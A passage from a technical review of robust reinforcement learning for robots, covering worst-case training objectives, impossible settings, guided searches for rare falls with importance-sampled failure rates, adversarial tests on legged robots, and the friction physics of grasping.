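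| Half-cheetah: mass (PEARL) | 1,115 | 1,186 | 1,726 | 1,553 |

RoML raised the average over the worst 5% in all 18 experiments, though several gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The largest gain in the table is 17%, for the half-cheetah with random mass. The mean did not fall in that experiment, which fits the earlier evidence that ordinary training can stop before reaching the best average. However, only two of the five experiments in which the mean rose varied physics.

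The humanoid result looks more like a real trade-off. RoML gained 95 points in the worst 5% of settings and lost about 73 in the other 95%. Greenberg and colleagues observed that the policy handled heavy bodies by leaning forward so that gravity pulled the humanoid along. Leaning plausibly helps a heavy robot and slows an ordinary one, but they did not measure how much of the loss came from it.

In the last row, the half-cheetah with PEARL gained 71 points in the worst 5% of settings but lost 10% of its mean return. An engineer would have to value performance in those worst settings very highly to prefer the new policy.

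These are changes in return, and the half-cheetah task does not count falls. They show that ordinary training often leaves return in the worst settings below what the same network could achieve, but they are weaker evidence about falls than the hopper results.

The set of oversampled settings has to change as the policy does. Greenberg and colleagues also tried a naive sampler that tested 100 settings at the start and used only the five with the lowest returns for the rest of training. In one half-cheetah task with ten random properties, this approach had an average return of 1,340 over the worst 5% of settings, compared with 1,536 for ordinary training and 1,697 for RoML. The hardest settings for an untrained policy may not be the ones where a trained policy fails.

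### Predicting which settings will be hard

More recent methods try to find hard settings without running the policy on all of them. They train a small network on past episodes to predict the return at any parameter setting. They then draw many candidate settings, use the network to predict the return for each, and run the policy only on the ones they select.

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Robust*, identified a weakness in taking the candidates with the lowest predictions. As the number of candidates grows, the selected settings crowd into a small region around the hardest one. One of their tasks is a simulated moon lander with a randomized parameter between 4 and 20, which later work describes as engine strength. If the weakest engines are hardest and the algorithm keeps one candidate in 64, with perfect predictions it would keep only values between 4 and about 4.25, and the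 policy would stop practising with stronger engines. In a walking task with random target speeds, an earlier method of this kind collapsed with only eight candidates for each place in the batch.

Their remedy adds a bonus for choosing settings that differ from one another. In three tasks with randomized physics, the lander and two robot arms, it raised the average return over the worst 10% of settings by more than 8% compared with ordinary training, and by 73% for the lander. Protecting the worst settings did not visibly lower the overall average return in these tasks. The new method matched the best average return of ordinary training with fewer training steps, 1.3 times faster for the lander and 2.4 times faster for one of the arms.

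*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a delay in the predictions. The network learns how hard each setting was for the previous policy, but the algorithm needs a prediction for the next one. An update can change which settings are hardest, so the network can still rate a setting as hard just after the policy has mastered it. The paper's predictor takes the latest batch of results as input and forecasts returns after the coming update.

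The results for two tasks with randomized physics are averages over ten training runs:

| Training method | Lander: worst 50% | Lander: worst 10% | Robot arm: worst 50% | Robot arm: worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 243.0 | 185.5 | 83.8 | 70.1 |
| Plain CVaR | 184.2 | 96.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |
| Earlier predictive sampling | 268.5 | 251.8 | 84.7 | 75.7 |
| New predictive sampling | 285.3 | 265.8 | 86.5 | 78.3 |

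Plain CVaR training evaluates a batch of settings and updates the policy on the worst ones, much as EPOpt does. On the lander, it roughly halved the return in the worst 10% of settings, which it was meant to protect. The new sampler raised that return by 43% compared with ordinary training. Wen and colleagues describe the sampler's average returns as competitive.

As with M2TD3 on the pendulum, a failed attempt at tail training did not show that the low returns were unavoidable or hard to prevent. The result also means that the choice of sampler can matter as much as the choice of objective, and these experiments do not fully separate their effects.

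Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, give more weight to difficult physics without switching to it entirely. Their method keeps a collection of simulators with different parameters. If simulator $k$ has an original weight $\rho_k$ and the current policy an estimated value $h_k$ in it, the new weight is

$$w_k \propto \rho_k\, e^{-\beta h_k}.$$

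A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on simulators where the policy does badly, and a limit on the total change in the weights determines $\beta$. In the two-floor example, with returns used in place of $h_k$ and $\beta = 0.001$, policy A's fall would raise the weight of the slippery floor from 2% to 27%. A's weighted average return would then be about 2,215, well below B's 2,900. For policy B, which does equally well on both floors, the weights would stay at 98% and 2%.

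Kim and Sreenath trained a simulated two-legged walker with physical parameters between 80% and 120% of normal, using a second network to reweight the outcomes of individual movements toward worse ones. They then repeated the training without the reweighting. The two policies performed about equally well between 90% and 110% of normal. Further out, the policy trained without reweighting deteriorated, while the other's performance stayed nearly level. Part of that difference appeared within the training range, where training without reweighting included the difficult physics but gave it no extra weight.

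The other experiment tested whether protecting against rare failures makes a policy less accurate under ordinary conditions. A simulated drone had to move a load hanging from a cable along a set path. Within the training range, the load strayed from the path by 7.8 cm with domain randomization, 9.1 cm with EPOpt and 7.6 cm with the new reweighting method. EPOpt's error was about 17% larger than domain randomization's, while the reweighting method did not reduce accuracy. The experiment also counted crashes, but with loads twice as heavy as any in training, so the crash rates are not evidence about rare regimes.

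### Impossible settings

The main objection to training for the worst case is that some settings may be impossible. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a cart on a frictionless slope. The cart must stay near the middle, and its motor has limited force. The angle of the slope changes between episodes, and the policy does not receive it as an input.

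Suppose the motor can accelerate the cart by at most 5 m/s². Gravity pulls it down a slope of angle $\theta$ with an acceleration of $9.81 \sin\theta$, so the cart can stay in place only if

$$9.81 \sin\theta \le 5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta \le 30.6^\circ.$$

If training draws angles uniformly between −33 and 33 degrees, no policy can succeed on about 7% of the draws. At 33 degrees, gravity accelerates the cart by 0.34 m/s² more than the motor can counter, so the cart slides away whatever the policy does.

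Suppose an episode scores 1 if the cart is still near the middle at the end and 0 otherwise. The worst-case return over this range is then 0 for every policy. Max-min training therefore gives the same value to a policy that holds the cart on every feasible slope and one that never turns on the motor. If training concentrates on the steepest slopes, every episode scores 0 and the policy learns nothing.

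CVaR at 5% has the same problem, because hopeless slopes fill the worst 5%. With 240 draws, EPOpt would get about 17 hopeless slopes on average and keep 12 episodes at ε = 0.05, so once the policy could hold the cart on the other slopes, an update would often contain only hopeless ones. CVaR at 10% still works, because almost a third of its worst cases are feasible. The fraction therefore has to be larger than the share of impossible settings, and engineers often do not know that share.

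Expected-return training works better here. The slopes where every policy fails waste 7% of the training, but they lower every policy's average return by the same amount, so they don't change which policy is best.

Max-min training can still fail if the agent's behaviour affects its return in settings where it cannot succeed. Lanier and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent searches a platform surrounded by lava for a hidden goal. The agent loses one point per step, up to 20. It loses 15 points if it steps into the lava, which also ends the episode. Most of the possible goals lie in the lava, where reaching them gives no reward. Max-min training and training for the average both produced an agent that jumped into the lava at once, because that lost fewer points than a long search that would usually fail. The agent therefore also failed when the goal was on the platform and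 easy to reach.

### Excluding what no policy can do

Lanier and colleagues' method, FARR, restricts worst-case training to feasible settings. It treats training as a game between a policy and an adversary that chooses the physics. For each setting the adversary may choose, the method trains a separate specialist policy and checks whether it reaches a required return. If the specialist does not reach it, the adversary receives a large penalty for choosing that setting. The adversary therefore does best by choosing settings that are difficult for the general policy but possible for a specialist.

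They explain the effect with a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets. The left cabinet is easy to reach, the middle is harder, and the right is locked. The robot loses points for a failed attempt. Without the penalty, the adversary puts the bowl in the locked cabinet and the robot learns never to try. With it, the adversary uses the middle cabinet and the robot learns to fetch the bowl. On the slope, the same penalty would rule out 33 degrees and leave the adversary with angles up to about 30, where practice is useful.

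Lanier and colleagues also tested FARR on the half-cheetah, the hopper and the two-legged walker, with random horizontal pushes whose distribution the adversary chose. Plain max-min training concentrated on distributions that made walking practically impossible, and the policy failed to learn. FARR had the best worst-case return among feasible distributions, although training for average return did about as well in some cases, such as the hopper at the strictest threshold. The experiment varied pushes, not mass or friction, so it is indirect evidence about rare physics.

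The engineer has to choose the required return, and setting it too high can leave avoidable failures unaddressed. Suppose a robot could cross an icy floor only by shuffling, for a return of 1,000. If the required return were 1,500, FARR would classify the floor as infeasible and stop protecting the robot there, even though the robot could have avoided falling.

Tiboni and colleagues developed DORAEMON, which does not need specialists. It starts with a narrow training distribution and makes it as broad as possible while keeping the policy's success rate above a chosen level. It broadens the distribution in small steps, predicting the success rate for each step by reweighting episodes it has already run. If the success rate falls below the chosen level, the method looks for a nearby distribution where the policy succeeds more often, usually a narrower one.

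If slopes are drawn uniformly and the policy holds the cart wherever possible, a required success rate of 90% would let the range grow to about 34 degrees either way, and a rate of 50% would let it grow to about 61 degrees. The required success rate therefore limits how often training includes slopes on which no policy could hold the cart, and nobody has to work out where those slopes begin.

However, DORAEMON does not protect a rare regime. Its requirement applies to the overall success rate, so successes in common conditions can hide a rare failure here too. It also treats failures on feasible slopes the same as failures on slopes that are too steep.

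### Telling neglect from impossibility

The difference between the best achievable return at a setting and the return of the policy under test is the regret:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, \xi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \xi) - J(\pi, \xi).$$

A specialist policy provides an estimate of the first term. In the floor example, with an oily floor added on which nothing can stay up, the returns would be:

| Floor | Policy A | Specialist | Regret |
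|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Slippery | 100 | 2,900 | 2,800 |
| Oily | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Policy A has the same low return on the slippery and oily floors, but its regret shows that a better return is possible only on the slippery floor.

A specialist that stays upright proves that the setting is feasible, but one that falls does not prove the opposite, because it may only have trained badly. Repeated failures over several training runs are stronger evidence, but still not proof. For the slope, a short calculation gives the physical limit and so shows whether a setting is feasible. Similar calculations may be possible for a robot whose motors cannot support its load.

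A specialist also has the advantage of training on one setting, so it never has to find out which physics it faces. High regret can therefore come from missing information as well as from the objective. Suppose the specialist succeeds in a setting where the average-trained policy fails. If a general policy trained for CVaR also succeeds there, missing information did not cause the failure. If it fails, the settings may make conflicting demands that no single policy can meet without knowing the physics, though poor training could also be the cause.

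Rajeswaran and colleagues made part of this comparison. They trained specialists for hoppers with torso masses of 3, 6 and 9, and each tended to fall when the mass differed even slightly from the one it was trained on. A single policy trained with ε = 0.1 succeeded at almost every mass they tested, with almost no loss of return. So when only torso mass varied, the policy did not need the mass as an input. They did not train specialists for the combinations of mass, friction, damping and inertia that still produced low returns, so it is unclear whether those failures were avoidable.

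Some methods use regret as the training objective and choose the settings with the largest gap between the policy's return and the best possible return. This avoids impossible settings, because the regret there is zero. But minimizing the largest regret is different from protecting the worst case. Suppose a policy earns 2,000 of a possible 3,000 points on gravel because it walks slowly, and 100 of a possible 600 on ice because it falls. The regret is 1,000 on gravel and 500 on ice, so training would concentrate on the slow walking rather than the fall.

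In the lava world, regret training set mostly reachable goals, which made it better practice than max-min training, but the agent's worst-case return on those goals was still lower than FARR's. Greenberg and colleagues tested PAIRED, a regret method, on the half-cheetah with random mass. It averaged 438 points over the worst 5% of settings, against 1,072 for ordinary training. PAIRED also did poorly on average, so the result probably reflects difficulty in training more than a flaw in regret as a measure.

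Covering the whole parameter space with specialists requires training many policies. To check which pushes were feasible, Lanier and colleagues trained seven specialists at each of 121 points on a grid of only two parameters, or 847 policies for each robot. Diagnosing known failures takes far fewer, because an engineer needs specialists only at the settings where the general policy falls.

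## Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Random testing draws conditions from the training distribution, so rarer falls take more episodes to find. A search uses earlier results to choose which conditions to try next. A single fall found this way proves that the policy can fail, but the proportion of falls during a search overstates how often they happen, because the search concentrates on hard conditions. A tester who records how strongly the search favoured each condition can correct for this and estimate the true rate.

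### A humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes

Uesato and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid that earned reward for standing with its head high. It started each episode in a different standing pose, taken from an episode in which another policy had stayed upright, so the task was feasible. In a second task, a policy drove a racing car around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure.

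Rare falls are hard to search for because each test gives only a yes or a no. If the humanoid stays up in 10,000 tests, the results contain no hint about which pose came closest to causing a fall. A network could learn to predict the final policy's falls, but only from many examples, and each would take about 110,000 episodes to collect. Uesato and colleagues instead used earlier versions of the same policy, which fell more often and had already left records of their episodes. Their search has four steps:

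1. Collect the last 200,000 training episodes. Each record contains the starting pose, the stage of training, the amount of random noise in the actions, and whether the robot fell.
2. Train a network to predict the probability of a fall from the other three items.
3. Draw 10,000 new starting poses at random and compute the prediction for each, which takes far less time than simulating them.
4. Run the final policy from the pose with the highest prediction. If it stays up, go back to step 3.

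The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find one failure. Each entry is the median over five policies, with the range in brackets.

| Task | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | not applicable | 5 (3 to 11) |

For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

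Replaying failures means rerunning the starting poses that had caused falls in training, most recent first. It was much cheaper than random testing for most of the humanoids, but for one of the five policies none of the old poses caused a fall. A policy can learn to handle the particular poses it fell from and still fall from others. (On the driving task, training used harder tracks than testing, so almost none of the recorded failures were valid test cases.)

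### From one failure to a failure rate

Finding a fall in 33 episodes doesn't show whether the policy falls once in 1,000 episodes or once in a million. Uesato and colleagues estimate the rate with importance sampling, which means testing some conditions more often than they occur and giving those results less weight.

Let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability of a fall under condition $x$. The tester draws conditions from the ordinary distribution $p$ and accepts each for testing with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. After $T$ tests, with $C_t = 1$ if test $t$ ended in a fall and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

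$$\hat P = \frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{C_t}{\sqrt{f(x_t)}}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\sqrt{f(x)}\,\big].$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{f(x_t)}$ corrects for how much more often the condition was selected for testing. $Z$ is the overall acceptance rate, which the tester can calculate from many draws without running the robot. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier, but with $Z$ known, the estimate is still correct on average as long as $f$ is above zero wherever a fall is possible.

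Accepting conditions in proportion to $\sqrt{f}$ gives the least noise when the predictor is accurate. If $q(x)$ is the probability of testing condition $x$, the variance depends on the sum of $p(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)$ over all conditions. This sum is smallest when $q$ is proportional to $p\sqrt{f}$. Accepting conditions in proportion to $f$ itself would leave too few tests for those under which the robot falls only occasionally.

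In a made-up example, a walking robot falls only when friction is low and the load is heavy. This combination occurs in 0.1% of draws, and the robot falls in 40% of those episodes, so its true overall fall rate is 0.04%. The predictor gives a fall probability of 25% for this combination and one in a million elsewhere.

- The acceptance probability is 0.5 in the corner and 0.001 elsewhere.
- $Z$ is therefore 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.0015.
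- The corner supplies 0.0005 of that 0.0015, so it receives a third of the tests.
- In 1,000 tests, about 333 are in the corner and about 133 end in a fall.
- The estimate is (0.0015/1,000) × (133/0.5), or about 0.04%.

The estimate is correct even though the predictor gave a 25% chance of a fall in the corner instead of 40%. A thousand random tests would reach the corner about once, and there is a two-in-three chance that they would include no falls.

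On the humanoid, 15,000 guided episodes gave an estimate of the failure rate that was within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. Random testing needed 510,000 episodes for the same accuracy, and those episodes would contain fewer than five falls on average. The driving task took 750 guided episodes, compared with 11,000 random ones. Estimating a failure rate takes far more episodes than finding one failure, because the tests have to cover every kind of failure that contributes to the rate.

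Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36. The policy chosen using the guided estimates fell less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. Average return usually rises fairly steadily during training, but the fall rate went up and down from one saved version to the next, and the final version was not the safest.

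The method works poorly when the predictor rates a dangerous region as safe. Suppose the walking robot also falls every time in a second corner, which makes up 0.01% of draws, and the predictor puts the chance of a fall there at one in a million too. The true failure rate is now 0.05%. About 94% of guided tests with 1,000 episodes never visit the second corner, and their estimates average about 0.04%. When a test visits it once, that single fall is weighted so heavily that the estimate rises to about 0.19%. Random testing would visit this corner slightly more often than the guided test does.

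This problem was smaller for the humanoid because a predictor trained on weaker policies tends to overestimate the danger, and this one also gave higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its data. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the number of tests. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with adaptive exploration to direct tests towards critical regions that ordinary sampling seldom reaches.

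### Do weaker policies fail in the same places?

The search works only if earlier versions of a policy fail in ways related to how the final version fails. In the ideal case, the probability of a fall is the difficulty of the starting pose multiplied by the weakness of the policy. The failures of early versions then show which poses are difficult. Misestimating the policy's overall weakness only multiplies $f$ by a constant, which changes neither the ranking of poses nor the estimated rate. Real policies may not fit this pattern, because training can remove one weakness and introduce another.

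Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, provide data that test this assumption. They took about 10,700 slightly altered starting positions from published training records for another simulated humanoid, which had to stay up for 300 steps, and reran them with the final policy. About 7% had caused a fall during training. Of these, 439 no longer did, while 406 positions that had been safe now caused one. These figures imply that the final policy fell from about 40% of the positions that had caused a fall in training and 4% of the others. Old failures are therefore a good guide to where to look, but more than half of the final policy's falls came from positions that had been safe during training.

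A predictor can still find new failures by learning what the old ones have in common. Xu and colleagues trained networks to simulate whole episodes, including the policy's actions, and ranked positions by how often the simulated robot fell. Of 50 positions chosen by ten such networks together, an average of 21.5 caused falls that were not in the training records. Ten simpler networks that predicted falls directly from the position, as Uesato and colleagues' did, found 14.3, and random choice would find about three. The final policy fell from 6.6% of positions, thousands of times as often as Uesato and colleagues' humanoid, so the experiment doesn't show how well old failures predict new ones when failures are very rare.

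Failures can also carry over between separately trained agents. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for mazes in which agents with human-level average performance failed. They found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Other agents, including some with very different network designs, failed in the same mazes. The mazes don't involve physical properties such as friction or mass, but the agents show the same pattern of high average performance with severe failures in particular settings.

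Starting poses and racetracks are not dynamics parameters either. The humanoid's sensor readings include its joint angles and speeds, so it can detect a bad starting pose at once, which it can't do with a slippery floor. Hidden physics is therefore an unlikely explanation for the humanoid's falls. The more likely causes are a network that was too small or training that stopped short of the best policy. Uesato and colleagues' results are strong evidence that a policy can have failures too rare for ordinary testing to find, but they don't show how often low friction or a heavy load causes such failures.

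### Attacks on a four-legged robot

A search can also adjust its disturbances during an episode in response to the robot's movements. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a second policy rewarded for making a four-legged ANYmal robot fall.

Shi and colleagues began with a simple walking policy on flat ground in simulation. Four standard tests with random pushes of up to 100 newtons produced no falls in 1,000 trials, but the adversary made the robot fall every time with pushes within the same limit. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to bring the robot down with joysticks, and only three succeeded.

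Their harder target was a controller from the winning team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in underground environments. The adversary could do three things, all within limits based on field experience:

- change the commanded speed, up to 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways, and the commanded turn rate;
- add an error of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its own orientation;
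- push on the feet with up to 15 newtons, to imitate stumbles and slips.

None of these disturbances was enough on its own to make the robot fall, but any two together made it fall. Tests that vary one disturbance at a time would therefore have found no failures, just as sweeps of one parameter miss combinations of extreme values.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the attack on a physical ANYmal, using only commands and orientation errors because they could not reproduce the forces on the feet. The robot lost its balance on flat ground when the orientation errors were allowed to reach 3°, and they stopped the test before it hit the floor. It stayed upright when the errors were limited to 2°. Both results matched the simulation, which is good evidence that the weakness was not an artifact of the simulator.

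Shi and colleagues removed this weakness by continuing to train the controller in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the adversary 5% of the time. A newly trained adversary then failed to bring the robot down with orientation errors of up to 5°, either in simulation or on the real robot. On four types of terrain, the average error in following commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s. This suggests that the controller originally fell because its training had not prepared it for such sequences, not because preventing the falls would have made ordinary walking much worse.

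Retraining a policy against the failures found in one search doesn't guarantee that it will withstand the next. In an experiment with the simple policy, the adversary could push the robot only towards one side. After the policy was retrained against those pushes, a new adversary that could push either way made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing it towards the other side.

Shi and colleagues also tried rewarding the adversary for lowering the walking policy's return. The robot followed its commands badly but did not fall. Under that reward formula, a fallen robot receives zero reward, while one that keeps walking badly can accumulate penalties, so the adversary scored higher by keeping it upright. A search for the lowest return can therefore miss falls, so a tester who cares about falls should search for them directly.

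### Searches over terrain

In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) looked for many kinds of failure at once. They used a quality-diversity search, which keeps a collection of test cases that differ in a chosen way and tries to make each as difficult as possible. Each test case was a terrain, described by 64 numbers that set the position, size and shape of eight bumps or hollows. Terrains counted as different if they caused different mixtures of problems, such as stumbling, turning off course or hitting the ground hard.

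The search ran the robot 20 times on each terrain and favoured terrains where it failed consistently, which reduces the risk of mistaking bad luck for a weakness. For Cassie, a two-legged robot, the search ran about four million simulated episodes in around eight hours on two graphics cards. It produced 930 terrains, and on 598 of them the robot's pelvis hit the ground in at least one run. On a platform of one particular width, the robot consistently veered to one side, a fault that hand-made terrains might never have revealed.

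Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues then gave the controllers more training, with the same number of episodes but different terrains. These are the success rates on terrains held back for testing, where a collision of the pelvis or body counts as a failure:

| Robot | Terrain in further training | Hand-made terrain | Hard random terrain | Terrain from the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie | Hand-made | 99.7% | 92.8% | 74.3% |
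| Cassie | Half hand-made, half hard random | 98.4% | 98.2% | 87.6% |
| Cassie | Half hand-made, half from the search | 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| ANYmal | Hand-made | 97.1% | 86.5% | 59.8% |
| ANYmal | Half hand-made, half hard random | 97.6% | 95.4% | 87.6% |
| ANYmal | Half hand-made, half from the search | 98.0% | 97.6% | 91.4% |

Training on terrain found by the search fixed most of the failures without reducing success on hand-made terrain. Training on hard random terrain gave much of the same improvement, especially for ANYmal, so a large part of the gain came from practising on more varied ground. The original policies had trained only on hand-made terrain, so many of these failures occurred in conditions that were absent from training rather than rare in it.

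*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies rare failures. In one simulation, a Go2, which is a four-legged robot, walked over bumps and hollows up to 10 cm high or deep. It failed in 3.58 of every 10,000 episodes. Failures included falls, hard knocks to the body or thighs, getting stuck and running out of time. At that rate, collecting 100 failures by random testing would take about 280,000 episodes.

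He and colleagues trained a network to predict failures, used it to choose difficult terrain for a specialist policy, and switched to that specialist whenever the predicted risk was high. After six rounds of training, the weighted failure rate fell to 2.43 per 10,000. Lowering the risk level at which the specialist took over reduced it to 1.47. Extra training on randomly chosen terrain barely changed the rate, which was 3.57 at best over three rounds, though the training settings also differed.

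In about 120,000 paired tests concentrated on difficult terrain, the new system succeeded in 681 cases where the original policy had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. Rerunning only the original policy's failures would have missed the 335 new ones.

### The missing search over friction and mass

Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues leave friction and ground stiffness to future work. Max-min methods such as M2TD3 search over masses and friction, but they do so to train a policy, and the tests described earlier varied at most three parameters. The published work does not seem to include a search over ten or more dynamics parameters of a walking robot with a weighted estimate of how often the falls occur.

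Uesato and colleagues' method could do this with little change. The simulator already draws the dynamics parameters, so a training run could save them with each episode's outcome. The four-parameter corner in the Atlas R1 example has a probability of one in 10,000, so a pool of 100,000 random candidates would contain about ten cases from it. If the predictor ranked these as the most dangerous, the tester could run all ten within minutes.

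Teaching the predictor to recognize such a corner is harder. The five-parameter corner, for example, would come up only about a dozen times in a training run. Weaker policies could help if they also fall in less extreme conditions nearby, because the predictor would then have more failures near the corner to learn from. But if training starts with mild physics, as it did for Rapid Motor Adaptation, there are no records of the early policies at the extremes.

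### Are these failures too unlikely to matter?

Uesato and colleagues' method takes every candidate from the ordinary distribution and also estimates the failure rate, so it largely avoids the objection that a search can find conditions too improbable for any robot to meet. Whether one fall in 110,000 episodes is acceptable depends on how much the robots are used and how serious a fall is. If 1,000 robots each completed 110 episodes a day from that distribution, there would be about one fall a day.

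The estimated rate depends on the distribution $p$, which for dynamics parameters usually reflects an engineer's judgement. If the conditions in use follow a different distribution $p'$, the tester can use importance sampling to correct the estimate without running new episodes, by multiplying the weight of each recorded fall by $p'(x)/p(x)$. In the example above, the corner with low friction and a heavy load had a probability of 0.1%. If worn feet and heavy loads in a warehouse raised that to 5%, the same 1,000 tests would give a fall rate of about 2% instead of 0.04%. This works only if the original tests covered the conditions that matter in the warehouse.

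The objection is stronger against Shi and colleagues, who did not estimate how often their attacks would occur by chance. They chose realistic limits for the attacks, and they used motion-capture cameras to measure real orientation errors of almost 3° on flat indoor ground. But an error of realistic size is much more likely than a sequence of errors and commands timed to unbalance the robot. Their best evidence against the objection comes from tests on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller quickly lost its balance and the retrained one reacted more robustly. They reported no failure rate for these demonstrations, but the results suggest that the adversary had exposed a weakness that also matters on difficult ground.

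Weights can become unreliable when a search changes conditions throughout an episode. He et al. multiply together one probability ratio per terrain change, so a few episodes can have enormous weights and dominate the estimate. In a separate test on a physical robot arm, where only the starting scene varied, their 50 weighted trials had an effective sample size of about 12.

Some of the conditions a search finds may also be impossible for the robot to handle or physically impossible. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues cannot guarantee that every terrain is passable or realistic. *ROBOGATE* warns that varying mass and size independently can misrepresent real objects, because a larger object of the same material is also heavier. Similarly, in a walking robot, a heavier battery changes both the torso's mass and its centre of mass, and a hot motor may lose strength while its joint friction changes.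 If $p$ treats such parameters as independent, the weights can make a common combination look extremely rare, or give a positive probability to one that cannot exist.

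## Manipulation: failures tied to friction, weight and contact

The manipulation counterpart of a fall is a drop, and the physics of a simple drop fits in one line. When two fingers squeeze an object from opposite sides with a force $N$ each, friction can hold it as long as

$$m\,(g + a) \le 2\mu N,$$

where $m$ is the object's mass, $g$ is 9.81 m/s², $a$ is the upward acceleration of the hand and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient.

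Two fingers pressing with 10 N each can hold 10 N, the weight of about 1 kg, at a friction coefficient of 0.5. At 0.2, they can hold only 4 N, or about 0.4 kg. If a bottle's friction coefficient is 0.5 when dry and 0.2 when wet, the fingers can hold a dry 800 g bottle or a wet 300 g bottle, but a wet 800 g bottle slides out. Testing only a heavy dry bottle and a light wet one would miss this failure.

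The change from holding to dropping is abrupt. An object just within the grip's weight limit doesn't move at all. At a friction coefficient of 0.2, a 450 g object is only about 10% too heavy, but it slides 5 cm in a third of a second, and faster if friction falls once it starts moving. Lifting too quickly can also cause a drop. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, the same 10 N grip holds an 850 g object at rest, but the object slips if the hand accelerates upwards at 2.5 m/s².

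Squeezing harder helps, but the wet 800 g bottle needs about 20 N per finger. This grasp can't hold it if the gripper can't supply that force or if the bottle would crumple under it.

### How often training draws a heavy, slippery object

In *GOTT* (2026), a paper on moving objects with different robot hands, the simulator varies the object's mass and friction during training. At every reset, it multiplies the object's normal mass by a factor drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 3.0 and draws its friction uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5.

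Let $F$ be the squeeze that just holds an object of normal mass at a friction of 1. Across these ranges, the squeeze needed for a two-finger grasp runs from a third of $F$ to $6F$. A policy that used the same squeeze for every object would drop 5% of them at $4F$, 1% at $5F$ and none at $6F$. (This treats the object's friction as the friction at the contact.)

If the reward penalises effort, the threshold rule for sacrificing a rare regime implies that squeezing with $5F$ gives a higher average return than $6F$ when the penalty for the extra effort exceeds about a hundredth of the return lost in a drop. Expected-return training would then favour the weaker grip, which drops the heaviest, most slippery 1% of objects. A policy that detected the first slip and tightened its fingers in time could avoid this trade-off. These figures are derived from the published ranges and the grasp formula,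 so they illustrate how a rare failure could arise but aren't evidence that *GOTT*'s policy has one.

The simulator's contact settings can also remove slippery objects from training. Simulators use a rule to combine the friction coefficients of two touching surfaces. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), which trained an arm to insert a rod into a hole, used the larger of the two coefficients and set the gripper pads' coefficient to 2. Under that rule, an object with a coefficient of 0.1 is as easy to hold as one with a coefficient of 1.5, because the combined value is 2 in both cases.

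An earlier system, OmniReset, had set the pads' friction coefficient to 100. By the formula above, fingers pressing with 10 N each would then hold about 200 kg. *A Balanced Data Diet* identifies this setting as a significant cause of the gap between simulation and reality, because almost any squeeze held the object, even in physically implausible grasps. When the researchers trained policies from scratch at pad frictions of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, only training at 2 was stable. The policies at lower friction trained only on slippery contact, so neglecting it could not have raised their average return. The problem was therefore the training itself rather than how the average weighted different conditions. As a result, the final policy had no practice at low friction.

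### Pushing, turning and catching

Pushing is more forgiving than grasping because a puck that slides too far is still on the table. But in the pushing experiments by Peng and colleagues, holding the puck's friction fixed in training nearly halved success on the real arm. This failure came from a lack of variety in training, and the overall success rates don't show how the policies performed at the edges of the randomized ranges.

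OpenAI applied randomized simulation to harder contact problems, turning objects in a robot hand in 2018 and solving a Rubik's cube in 2019. Researchers at Rice University and the Robotics and AI Institute describe the randomization in the Rubik's cube project as a curriculum that scales up as training proceeds. Training therefore reaches the most extreme physics last, as it does under the schedule for Rapid Motor Adaptation.

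Ren, Wang and colleagues also studied a task with very little margin for error in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026). A robot arm has to catch a ball on a flat plate 24 cm across and keep it there. Training sampled the ball's radius from 2 to 4 cm, its friction from 0 to 0.1 and its restitution (the fraction of its speed it keeps in a bounce) from 0.4 to 0.7.

Restitution can determine whether a ball lands back on the plate after its first bounce. If a ball hits the centre of a level, motionless plate at 3 m/s downwards and 0.3 m/s sideways, with a restitution of 0.4, it lands again 7 cm from the centre. With 0.7, it stays in the air longer, drifts 13 cm and misses the plate. Even a ball at rest is hard to keep on the plate. If the plate tilts by one degree, a solid ball rolls from the centre to the edge in about 1.4 seconds, and the physical test required the robot to keep it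 on for ten seconds.

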